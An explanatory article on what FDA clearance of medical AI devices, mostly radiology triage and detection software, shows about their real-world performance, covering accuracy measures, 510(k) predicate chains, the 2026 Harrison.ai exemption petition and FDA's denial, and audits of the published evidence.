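# What regulatory clearance of medical AI shows about its performance in use

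## Medical AI devices, their accuracy measures and the routes to market

A medical AI device is a product that uses artificial intelligence to help diagnose, monitor or treat disease. Most are programs that analyze medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans or mammograms, and return a mark, a score or an alert. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a maker may sell such a product, and its list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,600 entries by September 2026. Whether FDA permission shows how well the software will perform on a particular hospital's patients is a separate question.

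### One head CT, from scanner to radiologist

A confused woman who takes blood thinners arrives at an emergency department after a fall. The doctor worries about bleeding inside her skull and orders a CT scan, which produces a stack of cross-sectional X-ray images of the head. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's image archive. The scan also joins the radiologists' worklist, the queue of studies to be read, where it can wait a long time on a busy night.

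A copy of the scan also goes to the AI software, on a hospital server or in the maker's cloud. The software first checks that it can handle the type of scan, such as a head scan without contrast dye. Then a neural network, a program that its makers fitted to many earlier scans with known answers, computes a score that rises with the signs of bleeding. If the score passes a cutoff, the software flags the scan by moving it to the top of the worklist or sending an alert to the radiologist's screen or phone. The radiologist opens the original images, reads the whole scan and decides whether there is a bleed. The flag affects how soon the radiologist reads the scan but is not supposed to influence the diagnosis.

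If the score stays below the cutoff, the software does not flag the scan, which keeps its place in the queue until a radiologist reads it. This arrangement is part of the legal definition of the product in the US. Under the rule for triage software in the Federal Register's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), the device works "in parallel with the standard of care", which remains the default for every case. A patient whose bleed the software misses should therefore lose only the chance of an earlier reading, provided that radiologists do not come to treat unflagged scans as safe. A false flag moves other patients' scans down the queue.

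Radiologists call this kind of product CADt, for computer-aided triage. CADe, computer-aided detection, marks suspicious places on the image itself. A current example is DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which detects and localizes suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that FDA cleared it in September 2026. The product runs on a foundation model, a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. CADx, computer-aided diagnosis, scores how suspicious a finding is after the radiologist has picked it out, such as a lump on a mammogram. Some products do both and are called CADe/x. A hospital may buy detection software as a complete package with its own review workstation or as an add-on inside equipment it already owns. FDA's guidance for makers, *Computer-Assisted Detection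 Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), covers both options.

These types of software need different tests. A test of CADe has to check that the software marks the right spot and count any marks elsewhere. A test of CADx can take the spot as given. A test of CADt has to measure time as well as correctness. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes an April 2026 letter in which FDA refused to treat detection and diagnosis software as interchangeable because the two tasks require different evaluation methods. A good result for finding lung nodules is no evidence that the same company's software can grade them.

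### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose the bleed software runs on 1,000 emergency head CTs, and 100 of those patients have a bleed. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No bleed | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 90 of 135, or 67%. Radiologists experience PPV directly during a shift, since one alert in three is false. PPV depends on how common bleeds are among the patients scanned as well as on the software.

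Plain "accuracy", the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor measure when disease is uncommon. A program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 900 of these 1,000 patients, or 90%, while missing every bleed.

The table also depends on where someone sets the operating threshold, the network score above which the software raises a flag. Suppose the maker lowers it, and the software now catches 95 of the 100 bleeds but also flags 135 of the 900 patients without one. Sensitivity rises to 95%, while specificity falls to 85% and PPV to 41%. With the same network and the same patients, the software catches five more bleeds and raises 90 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a late diagnosis is and how many false alarms the radiologists will tolerate before they stop paying attention.

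Researchers summarize a system's performance across all possible thresholds with the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with a bleed gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without one, with ties counting as half. The 1,000 patients above form 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.95 means that the software puts 85,500 of them in the right order. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

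AUC measures how well software ranks cases, but a hospital runs the software at one threshold, which can be badly placed even when the AUC is high. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) collected the figures that makers had reported for FDA-listed devices. Most of the reported scores were above 0.80, but a few devices had this problem, combining a high AUC with very low sensitivity or specificity.

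Filling in the table also requires knowing whether each of the 1,000 patients has the condition, including the 865 whom the software did not flag. In a study, researchers determine this with a reference standard, such as the agreed reading of several expert radiologists. In daily practice, nobody fills in the table. FDA wrote in its April letter that, with screening mammograms, a physician often cannot tell a true flag from a false one without sending the patient for a biopsy. A radiologist using the product every day may therefore have only a vague idea of its sensitivity.

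### Routes to the US market

FDA regulates AI software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, and then under the same law as other devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, general wellness and keeping patient records from this definition. It has also excluded some programs that give clinicians recommendations, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for them. A hospital can therefore use a good deal of AI that FDA has never reviewed.

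FDA classifies devices by risk as low (class I), moderate (class II) or high (class III). Makers of devices in every class must meet general controls, which include registering with FDA, reporting adverse events and following rules on manufacturing quality. For class II, FDA can add special controls, which are testing, labeling and other requirements for a particular type of device. Most AI devices so far are class II.

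A maker can then reach the market by one of three main routes. The most common is the 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker picks a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and submits evidence that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it, which roughly means that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. FDA usually decides within 90 days of review time, according to the agency's description in *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

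A device of low or moderate risk with no predicate can go through De Novo classification, which FDA aims to complete in 150 review days. FDA assesses whether general controls, with special controls if necessary, can give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for later products that take the 510(k) route.

Premarket approval, the route for class III devices, is the most demanding of the three. The maker must supply clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, and cannot rely on an older product.

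The FDA *clears* a device through a 510(k), *grants* a De Novo request and *approves* a premarket approval application. "Authorized" covers all three. Approval is a legal term, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 892* (2024) uses to mean an FDA order on a premarket approval application or on a rarer equivalent, the product development protocol. News stories, company websites and quite a few journal articles use "FDA-approved" for all three routes, which wrongly implies that most AI devices went through premarket approval.

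The amount of scrutiny involved in the 510(k) route was disputed in 2026. Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology software, wanted FDA to exempt CADe, CADx, CADe/x and CADt products from 510(k) review if the company releasing them already held a clearance for such a device and committed to monitoring the new products on the market, publishing information and training users. FDA refused. In its letter, as Carey reports, it argued that one clearance does not show that a company is proficient even in the methods behind that product, let alone in those that the next one would need. It added that, for one type of CAD product, it had at some point put on hold every 510(k) that it eventually cleared over several years, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many of the makers had earlier authorizations. FDA was defending its own role, but this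 suggests that its reviewers read the test data and often find it inadequate. FDA kept the requirement for all the product types in the petition in a final order of September 17, 2026, as 康 (2026) reported in *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*.

The European Union has no central agency that clears devices. Instead, the maker puts a CE mark (for *Conformité Européenne*) on the product to declare that it meets the EU's Medical Device Regulation. This declaration is generally enough for the lowest-risk devices. Before marking anything riskier, which includes most software that informs a diagnosis, the maker must hire a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has designated to audit manufacturers. The notified body examines the maker's quality system and technical documentation, including an evaluation of the clinical evidence. A CE mark does not require a predicate, although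 a maker may in some circumstances rely on data from an equivalent device. Windecker and colleagues noted in 2025 that Europe had no dedicated public list of AI devices with the mark, so outsiders find these devices much harder to count or audit in Europe than in the United States.

### The size of the FDA list

FDA last updated its list on September 4, 2026, according to the agency's change log, *CDRH New* (2026). The list then held 1,614 entries, with decisions up to June 29. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, reported that 1,230 of them, or 76%, were in radiology and 154 were in cardiovascular medicine, the second-largest category. Mesko also reported that 1,553 entries, or 96%, came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval, the only one of the three routes that legally counts as FDA approval.

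By Mesko's count, FDA authorized 18 AI devices in 2016, 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025. The mix of devices has hardly changed. Windecker and colleagues found that 77% of the 903 devices on FDA's list in August 2024 were in radiology and 97% had been cleared by 510(k). In September 2026, Mesko found no authorized device that used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

The total is an imprecise count of authorized AI products. FDA compiles the list mainly by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms, so it can miss a product whose summary never mentions AI. FDA warns on the page that hosts the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not comprehensive. Each entry is an authorization, so a product can appear more than once if FDA also authorized a later version. An entry also doesn't show that any hospital uses the product.

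### Five claims about a device

People who say that a medical AI product "works" may mean any of five things. For the head CT software they would be:

1. The device is equivalent to a predicate. It has the same intended use as a bleed-triage product already on the market and is as safe and effective as that product.
2. The device is accurate on a test set. At a stated threshold it reached a certain sensitivity and specificity on a fixed collection of scans that its makers had not used to build it.
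3. The device is accurate at this hospital. It reaches acceptable figures on the patients who come through this emergency department, with these scanners and these scanning habits.
4. The device improves clinicians' decisions. Radiologists who have it find more bleeds, or find them sooner, than they would without it.
5. The device benefits patients. Fewer of them die or end up disabled.

A patient learns more from each claim than from the one before, and each is generally harder to establish. A later claim can be true even when an earlier one is not. A De Novo device, for example, has no predicate, so the first claim cannot apply to it, but it might still save lives. More importantly for a buyer, none of the claims guarantees the next. A device can be equivalent to its predicate when both are mediocre. A network can do well on scans from the hospitals that supplied the test set and badly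 on scans from a different make of scanner. Even if it is accurate in the new hospital, it may not change anyone's decisions, because the radiologists would have caught the same bleeds just as quickly or have learned to ignore the alerts. An earlier diagnosis helps the woman in the emergency department only if there is a treatment that works better when started earlier and someone starts it.

Evidence is scarcer toward the top of the list. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of the AI devices that FDA had authorized by December 2025. Lunde could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, which enrolls patients and then follows what happens to them. Three devices had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Such a search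 misses trials that don't name the product, so the true number is probably somewhat higher than three.

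## What an FDA clearance certifies

FDA's finding in a 510(k), the route that nearly all AI devices take, rests on a comparison with an earlier device, called the predicate. Under section 513(i) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it also has the same technological characteristics, it meets the standard. If its technology differs, the maker must show that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device, with clinical or scientific data if FDA asks for them. The differences must also not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

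Two companies rarely build a neural network in the same way, so AI makers usually have to supply data. But under the definition, the standard is still another product, the predicate. If the predicate misses one bleed in eight, a new device that also misses one in eight can meet that standard. The definition doesn't require radiologists to perform better with the device than without it, or patients to have better outcomes.

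FDA takes the intended use from the maker's proposed labeling, so the maker's wording largely determines what FDA's finding covers. The intended use can be narrow. For example, Clairity's breast software, which FDA authorized through De Novo in May 2025, uses a screening mammogram to estimate the chance of a breast cancer diagnosis within five years. FDA's text, which Innolitics' *DEN240047* reproduces, excludes detecting or diagnosing cancer from the intended use. A clinic that treated a low score as a sign that the current mammogram was clear would be using the software for a purpose FDA did not review.

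Under 21 CFR 807.97, a finding of substantial equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and a maker who gives the impression of official approval after clearance is misbranding its product.

### What the special controls add

For radiology software, most of what a 510(k) certifies comes from the special controls, which apply to every new device of a given type regardless of what its predicate did. Under the definition alone, a 510(k) would certify very little. Four rules in the Code of Federal Regulations cover the CAD products.

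| Rule (21 CFR) | Type of software | What the maker's tests must show |
|---|---|---|
| 892.2060 | CADx for lesions suspicious of cancer | Readers perform better with the device |
| 892.2070 | CADe | Readers perform better with the device |
| 892.2080 | CADt | The device provides effective triage, for example a shorter time to review |
| 892.2090 | CADe/x | Readers detect and diagnose better with the device |

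Under all four rules, the maker must also test the software without a reader. The test set must contain enough cases to estimate performance in each important subgroup, such as patients with related diseases or scans from different kinds of equipment. The labeling must describe the intended patients and users and summarize the tests.

For detection and diagnosis software, FDA goes well beyond equivalence and asks for some evidence that clinicians decide better with the software, at least on a fixed set of cases in a reader study. But the maker chooses the sites that supply the scans, so the evidence leaves out the buyer's own hospital. None of the four rules requires data on what happened to patients afterward.

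Software that marks possible cancers on mammograms was class III until January 2020 and needed premarket approval, a stricter review than clearance. Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* describes the order that moved it to class II, along with software for lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays.

### One clearance read closely

In August 2018, FDA cleared the Israeli company Aidoc's BriefCase, a triage product like the head CT software described earlier. Its 510(k) summary (K180647) is a few pages long. Makers write these summaries and FDA publishes them.

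BriefCase's intended use is to help hospitals and trained radiologists prioritize head CTs taken without contrast dye by flagging suspected bleeding. It runs alongside the normal reading of scans and is not a diagnostic device. The compressed preview image it shows is for information only. The radiologist remains responsible for viewing the full scan.

The predicate for Aidoc's BriefCase was Viz.ai's ContaCT, which FDA had authorized through De Novo six months earlier. ContaCT searches CT angiograms, which are scans taken with contrast dye, for blocked arteries in the brain and alerts a stroke specialist. BriefCase looks for bleeds, but FDA found the two products substantially equivalent. Both are intended for triage and notification, and both carry the risks of a missed alert and a false one. Because they detect different conditions, nobody could run them on the same scans and compare the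 scores. ContaCT had caught about 88% of blockages in its own test, but that result can't be used to judge how many bleeds BriefCase should catch.

Aidoc set a fixed performance goal of 80% for both the sensitivity and specificity of its software for detecting bleeds. It tested the software on 198 stored scans from two sites in the United States and one abroad, using radiologists' readings of the same scans as the correct answers. About half the scans showed a bleed. Sensitivity was 93.6% (95% confidence interval 86.6% to 97.6%) and specificity was 92.3% (95% confidence interval 85.4% to 96.6%). Both intervals are above 80%, so the software met the goal.

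These results are good but need careful interpretation. Half the scans in the test were positive, and about 92% of the software's flags were right. In an emergency department where one scan in ten shows a bleed, about 57% of flags would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity. Both figures are correct, but a radiologist who expected 92% and got 57% would think the product was broken.

Aidoc also measured speed. The software sent its notification after about four and a half minutes on average, while under normal practice a little over 70 minutes passed before anyone opened the scan. The difference between these figures is not a measure of time saved, because an alert saves time only if someone acts on it, and the study did not measure when radiologists opened the flagged scans.

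The clearance means that in 2018 Aidoc satisfied FDA that this version of BriefCase met the special controls and was as safe and effective for triage as ContaCT when BriefCase alerts radiologists to possible bleeds on head CTs and they still read every scan as usual. The evidence included 198 stored scans.

### Why equivalence can wear away along a chain

A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, which can serve in turn for a third. A test on a limited number of patients can show only that a device performs about as well as its predicate, so small declines in performance can add up along the chain, and a later device may perform much worse than the first.

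Suppose a triage product catches 92% of bleeds, and FDA accepts a successor whose sensitivity is up to 2 percentage points lower because it considers that difference too small to matter. The first successor could catch 90% of bleeds, the second 88%, and the fifth 82%. The fifth would miss 18 bleeds in 100, up from 8 for the original, even though each product was compared fairly with the one before it.

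No regulation sets a margin of 2 points. The real margin depends partly on study size and can be larger. The confidence interval for BriefCase's sensitivity was 11 points wide. Aidoc had about 100 patients with bleeds, but it would have needed about 700 to estimate a sensitivity near 92% to within 2 points either way. With samples that small, a successor several points worse can easily look just as good.

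A fixed performance goal limits the decline. If the whole confidence interval has to be above 80%, software tested on 100 scans with bleeds must detect about 89 of them, however poor its predicate was. The special controls have a similar effect, because each new CADe product must improve the performance of the readers who use it. The decline is therefore more worrying for types of software without such requirements. Even with a fixed goal, though, the performance of a whole product category could fall to just above the minimum.

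Another weak point is that the manufacturer chooses the predicate. Congress ruled out only devices that FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded. An old product that its maker stopped selling can still serve as a predicate.

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 back through their predicates. More than a third had an immediate predicate without AI. For some radiology devices, the nearest AI predicate dated from 2001. The software's task also often changed between a predicate and the device that cited it, which the researchers considered a safety concern.

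The research found few recalls that might have involved the AI component. This is only mildly reassuring, because somebody has to notice that software is wrong before anyone recalls it. Still, a change of task along the chain of cleared devices does not by itself make a product inaccurate, and BriefCase did well on its own test despite such a change. But the research undermines the assumption that a long chain of clearances counts as accumulated evidence. If the earlier devices did a different job, or did it without AI, their record is weak evidence about the newest device.

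### Coronary plaque: cleared products that may disagree

Plaque software is harder to evaluate because it is difficult to tell which product is right. Plaque is the fatty and chalky material that builds up in artery walls and can cause heart attacks. It is visible on a CT angiogram of the heart. Programs from companies such as HeartFlow, Cleerly and Elucid outline the artery wall on the scan and report the volume of plaque in cubic millimeters, often split into calcified and softer types. Cardiologists can use the volume to decide how aggressively to treat a patient or to see whether plaque has grown since the last scan.

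Measured plaque volume is very sensitive to where the software draws the plaque's edge. For example, a 20 mm stretch of artery with a channel 3 mm wide and a ring of plaque 1 mm thick around it contains about 250 cubic millimeters of plaque. If another program places the outer edge a quarter of a millimeter farther out, it will measure about 330 cubic millimeters in the same artery, a third more. That shift is about half the size of the finest detail that most heart CT scans can resolve.

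Several experts can look at a scan for a suspected bleed and usually agree. Plaque volume is harder to check because a coronary artery can't be removed from a living patient and measured. Companies have therefore compared their software with different standards: Cleerly with outlines drawn by expert readers, HeartFlow with ultrasound from a probe threaded inside the artery, and Elucid with tissue under a microscope. Each company's software can agree well with its own standard and still give different volumes from its competitors' software.

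*Reproducibility of Noncalcified Coronary Artery Plaque Burden Quantification From Coronary CT Angiography Across Different Image Analysis Platforms* (Oberoi et al., 2014) found that, in an earlier generation of software, repeated measurements agreed well on one platform but poorly between platforms. It advised doctors who follow a patient over time to stay with the same software. Today's neural networks may or may not agree better. A 510(k) clearance doesn't settle this, because the maker has to show that its product is equivalent to the predicate it chose, but doesn't have to compare it with everything else on the market.

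If a hospital changes AI supplier between a patient's two scans, the patient could appear to have fast-growing disease or an unusually strong response to a statin. This could happen even if both products were cleared and both clearances were sound as findings of equivalence.

### What the 510(k) is for

Critics have long regarded the 510(k) process's reliance on substantial equivalence as a defect in the law. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the process could not become a real evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as it used that standard. The committee advised replacing the process, but Congress kept it.

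The argument for the 510(k) process is that it screens devices with effort in proportion to their risk. Class II is for devices understood well enough that special controls can give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Triage software fits that description fairly well, since a radiologist still reads every scan.

Proving that a product benefits patients would also be extremely expensive. If earlier reading of scans cut deaths among patients with brain bleeds from 20% to 19%, a worthwhile gain, a trial would need about 25,000 such patients in each group to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. Few makers of triage software could pay for that trial, and the product would probably be several versions old when the results came in. A law requiring such a trial for each product would mainly reduce the number of products.

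This is a good reason not to blame FDA for failing to certify patient benefit, but it doesn't justify a hospital in assuming that benefit. FDA's screening is worth having only if it catches poor products. FDA had to argue that it does in response to the Harrison.ai petition, which the agency received in October 2025.

### The Harrison.ai petition

Harrison.ai filed the petition through a consulting firm, Rubrum Advising, under a provision that lets FDA exempt a class II device type from the 510(k) requirement if it decides a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. FDA published a notice in the Federal Register (2025) on December 29 and took comments until February 27, 2026. If FDA does not respond to such a petition within 180 days, the law treats it as granted.

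Under the proposal, a company with one clearance for a triage product could release more triage products without a 510(k), and a company with one clearance for CADe, CADx or CADe/x software could do the same for new products of any of those three types. In exchange, the company would monitor performance after release, let customers export the results, put the instructions inside the software and sell only to sites with a training program. The existing special controls would still apply, but FDA would no longer check before sale that a new product met them.

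The petition's main argument was about an "innovation gap". According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, it claimed that companies cut their products down for the US market and seek clearance for a few narrow tasks, because the process is burdensome and suits fast-changing software badly. Harrison.ai is itself an example. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company says it has nine FDA clearances covering 13 findings on chest X-rays and head CTs, while systems abroad check for more than 100 findings at once. It also cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. If nobody would read a chest X-ray until morning, imperfect software should be compared with having no reading for several hours.

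The petition also argued that the special controls for CADe, CADx and CADe/x are largely aligned, so a company that has met one set knows how to meet the others. As precedent, it cited partial exemptions that FDA had granted in 2018, and it built on a proposal from the first Trump administration. In January 2021, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had proposed permanent exemptions for 84 device classes whose 510(k) requirements the government had waived during the COVID-19 emergency. FDA later reversed that action. According to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Reverses HHS Action to Exempt Certain Medical Devices from 510(k) Requirements*, FDA objected that HHS had reportedly relied only on counts of adverse event reports, which are often incomplete.

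There is a gap in the number of findings on offer, but the company's post doesn't show whether patients in Sydney or London are healthier because of it. The post refers to "tangible patient benefit" abroad but gives no figures.

#### The radiologists' objections

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption outright. It pointed out that the proposal would let entirely new products, with new designs and data sources, reach patients without review, as well as updates to existing software. A buyer can infer little about a company's lung nodule software from its success with mammograms, because the images, the patients and the ways of failing all differ. RSNA also worried that radiology AI, unlike a broken scanner, can fail without anyone noticing, because when the software misses a finding, its result looks the same as the result for a normal scan.

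In the same letter, RSNA wrote that many radiology practices find that AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients and have to test them locally before using them. RSNA considered premarket review necessary but not sufficient.

The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) made ten recommendations in case FDA granted the petition with changes, and did not ask the agency to refuse it. Several dealt with how companies might game the scheme. A firm could seek an easy clearance just to qualify, then release a product for a much harder task. The ACR wanted FDA to rule out jumps such as those from detection software for flat chest X-rays to detection software for three-dimensional chest CTs, or from a narrow neural network to a broad foundation model.

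Its members also asked who would check these products if FDA stopped. The work would fall to hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. A large academic center might manage it, but a small community practice would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. Buyers would also know less about exempt devices, which would not have 510(k) summaries, the main public source of information about these products.

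The ACR partly supported the petitioner on one point. It suggested that if only people qualified to read the images on their own may use the software, FDA could consider judging the software by its own accuracy and drop the requirement to show that readers improve. Harrison.ai later asked for much the same, arguing that reader studies are costly and often unlike real practice. Both complaints have some merit, but reader studies are the only part of FDA's CADe and CADx requirements that tests whether doctors do better with the software.

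#### FDA's denial

FDA refused the exemption in a letter dated April 1, 2026, less than three weeks before it would have been granted by default if the agency had not responded. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reported that the agency argued that the exemption would not serve the public interest and, separately, that the law did not allow FDA to grant one.

Much of the dispute was about one of FDA's criteria for exempting a class II device. Either users must be able to detect harmful changes in the device readily, before anyone is hurt, or such changes must not materially raise the risk of injury or a wrong diagnosis. The petition claimed that radiologists would detect harmful changes by looking at the images. According to Carey, FDA replied that the software's output may lead to a misdiagnosis before the true state of a patient's disease is known. This seems right, and a radiologist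 who cannot tell from individual cases that a product has become worse also cannot tell whether it was worse than advertised when it arrived.

FDA also said that for each new use, a company must again work out the clinical workflow, a representative set of patients and a suitable reference standard. It objected that each company would judge the risk of its own device and decide how much monitoring was proportionate, with no mechanism for FDA to evaluate the plan. It instead pointed the company toward change control plans, which let a maker agree on future updates in advance.

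The most striking evidence in the letter was that, as described earlier, FDA had put on hold every 510(k) it eventually cleared under one CAD product code. FDA took this to show that experienced companies still submit inadequate tests. Harrison.ai replied that if every applicant has difficulty, including those with earlier clearances, FDA's expectations "merit a closer look". Carey reports that problems with performance testing contributed to every hold, but Harrison.ai wrote in its post that they did so "in most cases".

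The statistic is not enough to show which reading is right. FDA did not name the product code, and the reason for a hold can range from a missing analysis to a product that doesn't work. Holds are also common for other medical devices. Measuring how much FDA's screening catches would require knowing how often companies responded by improving the software or narrowing its claims, and how often they only supplied more paperwork. Harrison.ai usefully suggested that FDA track how often companies reduce the scope of their products in response to its feedback. The company sees these cuts as lost innovation, but some would presumably remove claims that the evidence never supported.

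Still, the record counts against the petition. Under it, FDA would have trusted companies with one clearance to test their next product properly, but in the only category for which FDA gave figures, many companies with earlier authorizations had not tested properly at the first attempt. FDA made the refusal final in an order in September 2026.

### Software that needs no clearance

FDA does not review all decision-support software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes such software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information about a patient or with general medical information, such as guidelines. It must support or advise a health professional, not a patient. And the professional must be able to review the basis for its advice independently, so that they do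 not rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads a patient's chart and suggests antibiotics, with the relevant guideline attached, can qualify. FDA used to treat such a program as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, but it relaxed this policy in January 2026. STAT, quoted in a later addition to *FDA Opens Comment on Rubrum Petition to Exempt Much AI from Review* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2025), reported that products that give one recommendation can now enter the market without review if they meet the other criteria. STAT added that the change appeared to allow unregulated generative AI for some medical tasks, such as summarizing a radiologist's findings.

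The exclusion is based on the assumption that a doctor will check the advice. This is realistic for a drug dose with a guideline beside it, but less so for a fluent summary of a long record, because checking the summary properly means doing the reading that the software was supposed to save.

The condition about images keeps nearly all of the radiology products on FDA's list subject to the agency's device rules. Software that drafts a radiology report from the images, for example, needs FDA's authorization. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its software for drafting these reports had received the designation, which brings closer contact with the agency during development but is not permission to sell. Software that summarizes the finished report for another doctor may need no authorization, even though dropping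 the "no" before "hemorrhage" would be just as dangerous in a summary as in a draft report.

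## What audits find in the public evidence for cleared devices

Several research teams have reviewed large sets of makers' public summaries to find out how much evidence outsiders can see. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and Daneshjou, 2021) covered 130 devices that the FDA had authorized by the end of 2020. For 126 of them, the makers reported only retrospective studies, which test software on existing scans or records. Most makers did not report testing at more than one site, and the paper includes an experiment on detecting collapsed lungs that shows why multi-site testing matters.

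Later teams worked through much longer lists of devices. In a 2024 audit reported by MedTech Dive, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues at the University of North Carolina looked for clinical validation, which they defined as any test of safety and effectiveness on real patient data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) recorded details such as the number of patients in each study and their race. Windecker and colleagues looked for clinical performance studies, and Lunde looked for registered trials.

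In the European Union, the clinical evidence behind a CE mark is not public, so audits there depend on journal articles. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) searched for papers on 100 radiology products with the mark in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the search for 173 products in a follow-up with the same main title.

| Audit | Devices | Cut-off | Where the team looked | Question | Main result |
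|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130 | End of 2020 | FDA summaries | What kind of study did the maker report? | 126 had only retrospective studies |
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, in MedTech Dive | 521 | 2022 | FDA's public database | Are there published tests on patient data? | 226 had none |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | July 2023 | FDA summaries and safety databases, journals | What did the maker disclose about the study, the patients and the risks? | Median sample of 300 where reported; 660 gave no demographics |
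| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | August 2024 | FDA's website | Did the maker report a clinical performance study? | 505 yes, 218 no, 180 did not say |
| Lunde | 1,357 | December 2025 | FDA summaries, a trial registry, PubMed | Is there a registered trial, and does it measure patient outcomes? | 34 had a trial, 3 with patient outcomes |
| Van Leeuwen and colleagues | 100 (CE-marked) | Spring 2020 | PubMed, makers | Is there a peer-reviewed paper? | 36 had one |
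| Antonissen and colleagues | 173 (CE-marked) | March 2023 | PubMed, makers, a product register | Is there a peer-reviewed paper? | 66% had one |

The US audits overlap heavily, because each later list contains most of the devices on the earlier ones. Their totals can't be added together.

### What makers report about their studies

Windecker and colleagues found a reported clinical performance study for 56% of devices, or 505 in all. FDA's website did not give the design of 259 of these studies. Of the rest, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomization and 12 were randomized trials. Makers gave a sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software catches, for only 183 of the 505 devices and a specificity for 176. A hospital therefore could not find the sensitivity of nearly two-thirds of these devices on FDA's website.

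Lin and colleagues found a sample size for fewer than half of the devices (323 of 691). The median was 300, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 135 to 700. The smallest study had 5 participants and the largest had 374,160. Only 127 makers reported how many sites had supplied the data, with a median of four sites.

A study of 300 cases, half of them with the disease, can measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within roughly 5 percentage points either way, which is enough to identify a poor product. But it would contain too few patients over 80, or scans from unusual scanners, to show whether the software performs as well in those cases.

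Chouffani El Fassi's team found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices, or 43%, and classed 148 of the others as prospectively validated. Lin and colleagues examined a longer list but counted only 53 devices with any prospective data. Much of the gap probably comes from the first team's broad definition of prospective validation, which included any test in patient care or on data collected after the study began. Chouffani El Fassi told MedTech Dive that having a doctor try an AI ultrasound probe and rate its usefulness from 1 to 5 would qualify.

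Such a test has some value. Chouffani El Fassi also worked with a group at Duke University on an algorithm for detecting worsening heart failure, and they learned from a prospective study that the user interface needed improvement, which stored records could not have shown. But a rating of 4 out of 5 does not show how many patients the software misses.

The audits also disagree on how many devices had a randomized trial. Lin and colleagues counted 6, Windecker and colleagues 12, and the North Carolina team 22, even though it reviewed the fewest devices. When makers describe a study in two or three sentences, classifying it takes a lot of guesswork.

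### No study, no study reported and no study found

Audits can correctly describe the same device in different ways. Aidoc's bleed-triage product BriefCase, for example, was tested on 198 stored scans. By their stated definitions, Windecker's team would record a clinical performance study, Chouffani El Fassi's a retrospective validation, and Lin's a sample size of 198. Lunde's team would record a device without a registered trial, unless the summary included a registry number.

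Only the 218 devices whose makers told FDA that they had not done a study should be described as having "no study." Omitting one is sometimes reasonable because, as Windecker and colleagues point out, software that builds worklists or links scans in an image archive may not need a clinical study to show equivalence. AuntMinnie's *Commercial AI devices lack clinical validation, study finds*, which gives the North Carolina count in more detail, reports that 123 of the 521 authorizations were for software used with image archives. Chouffani El Fassi said that the law did not require validation data for many of the devices in the audit.

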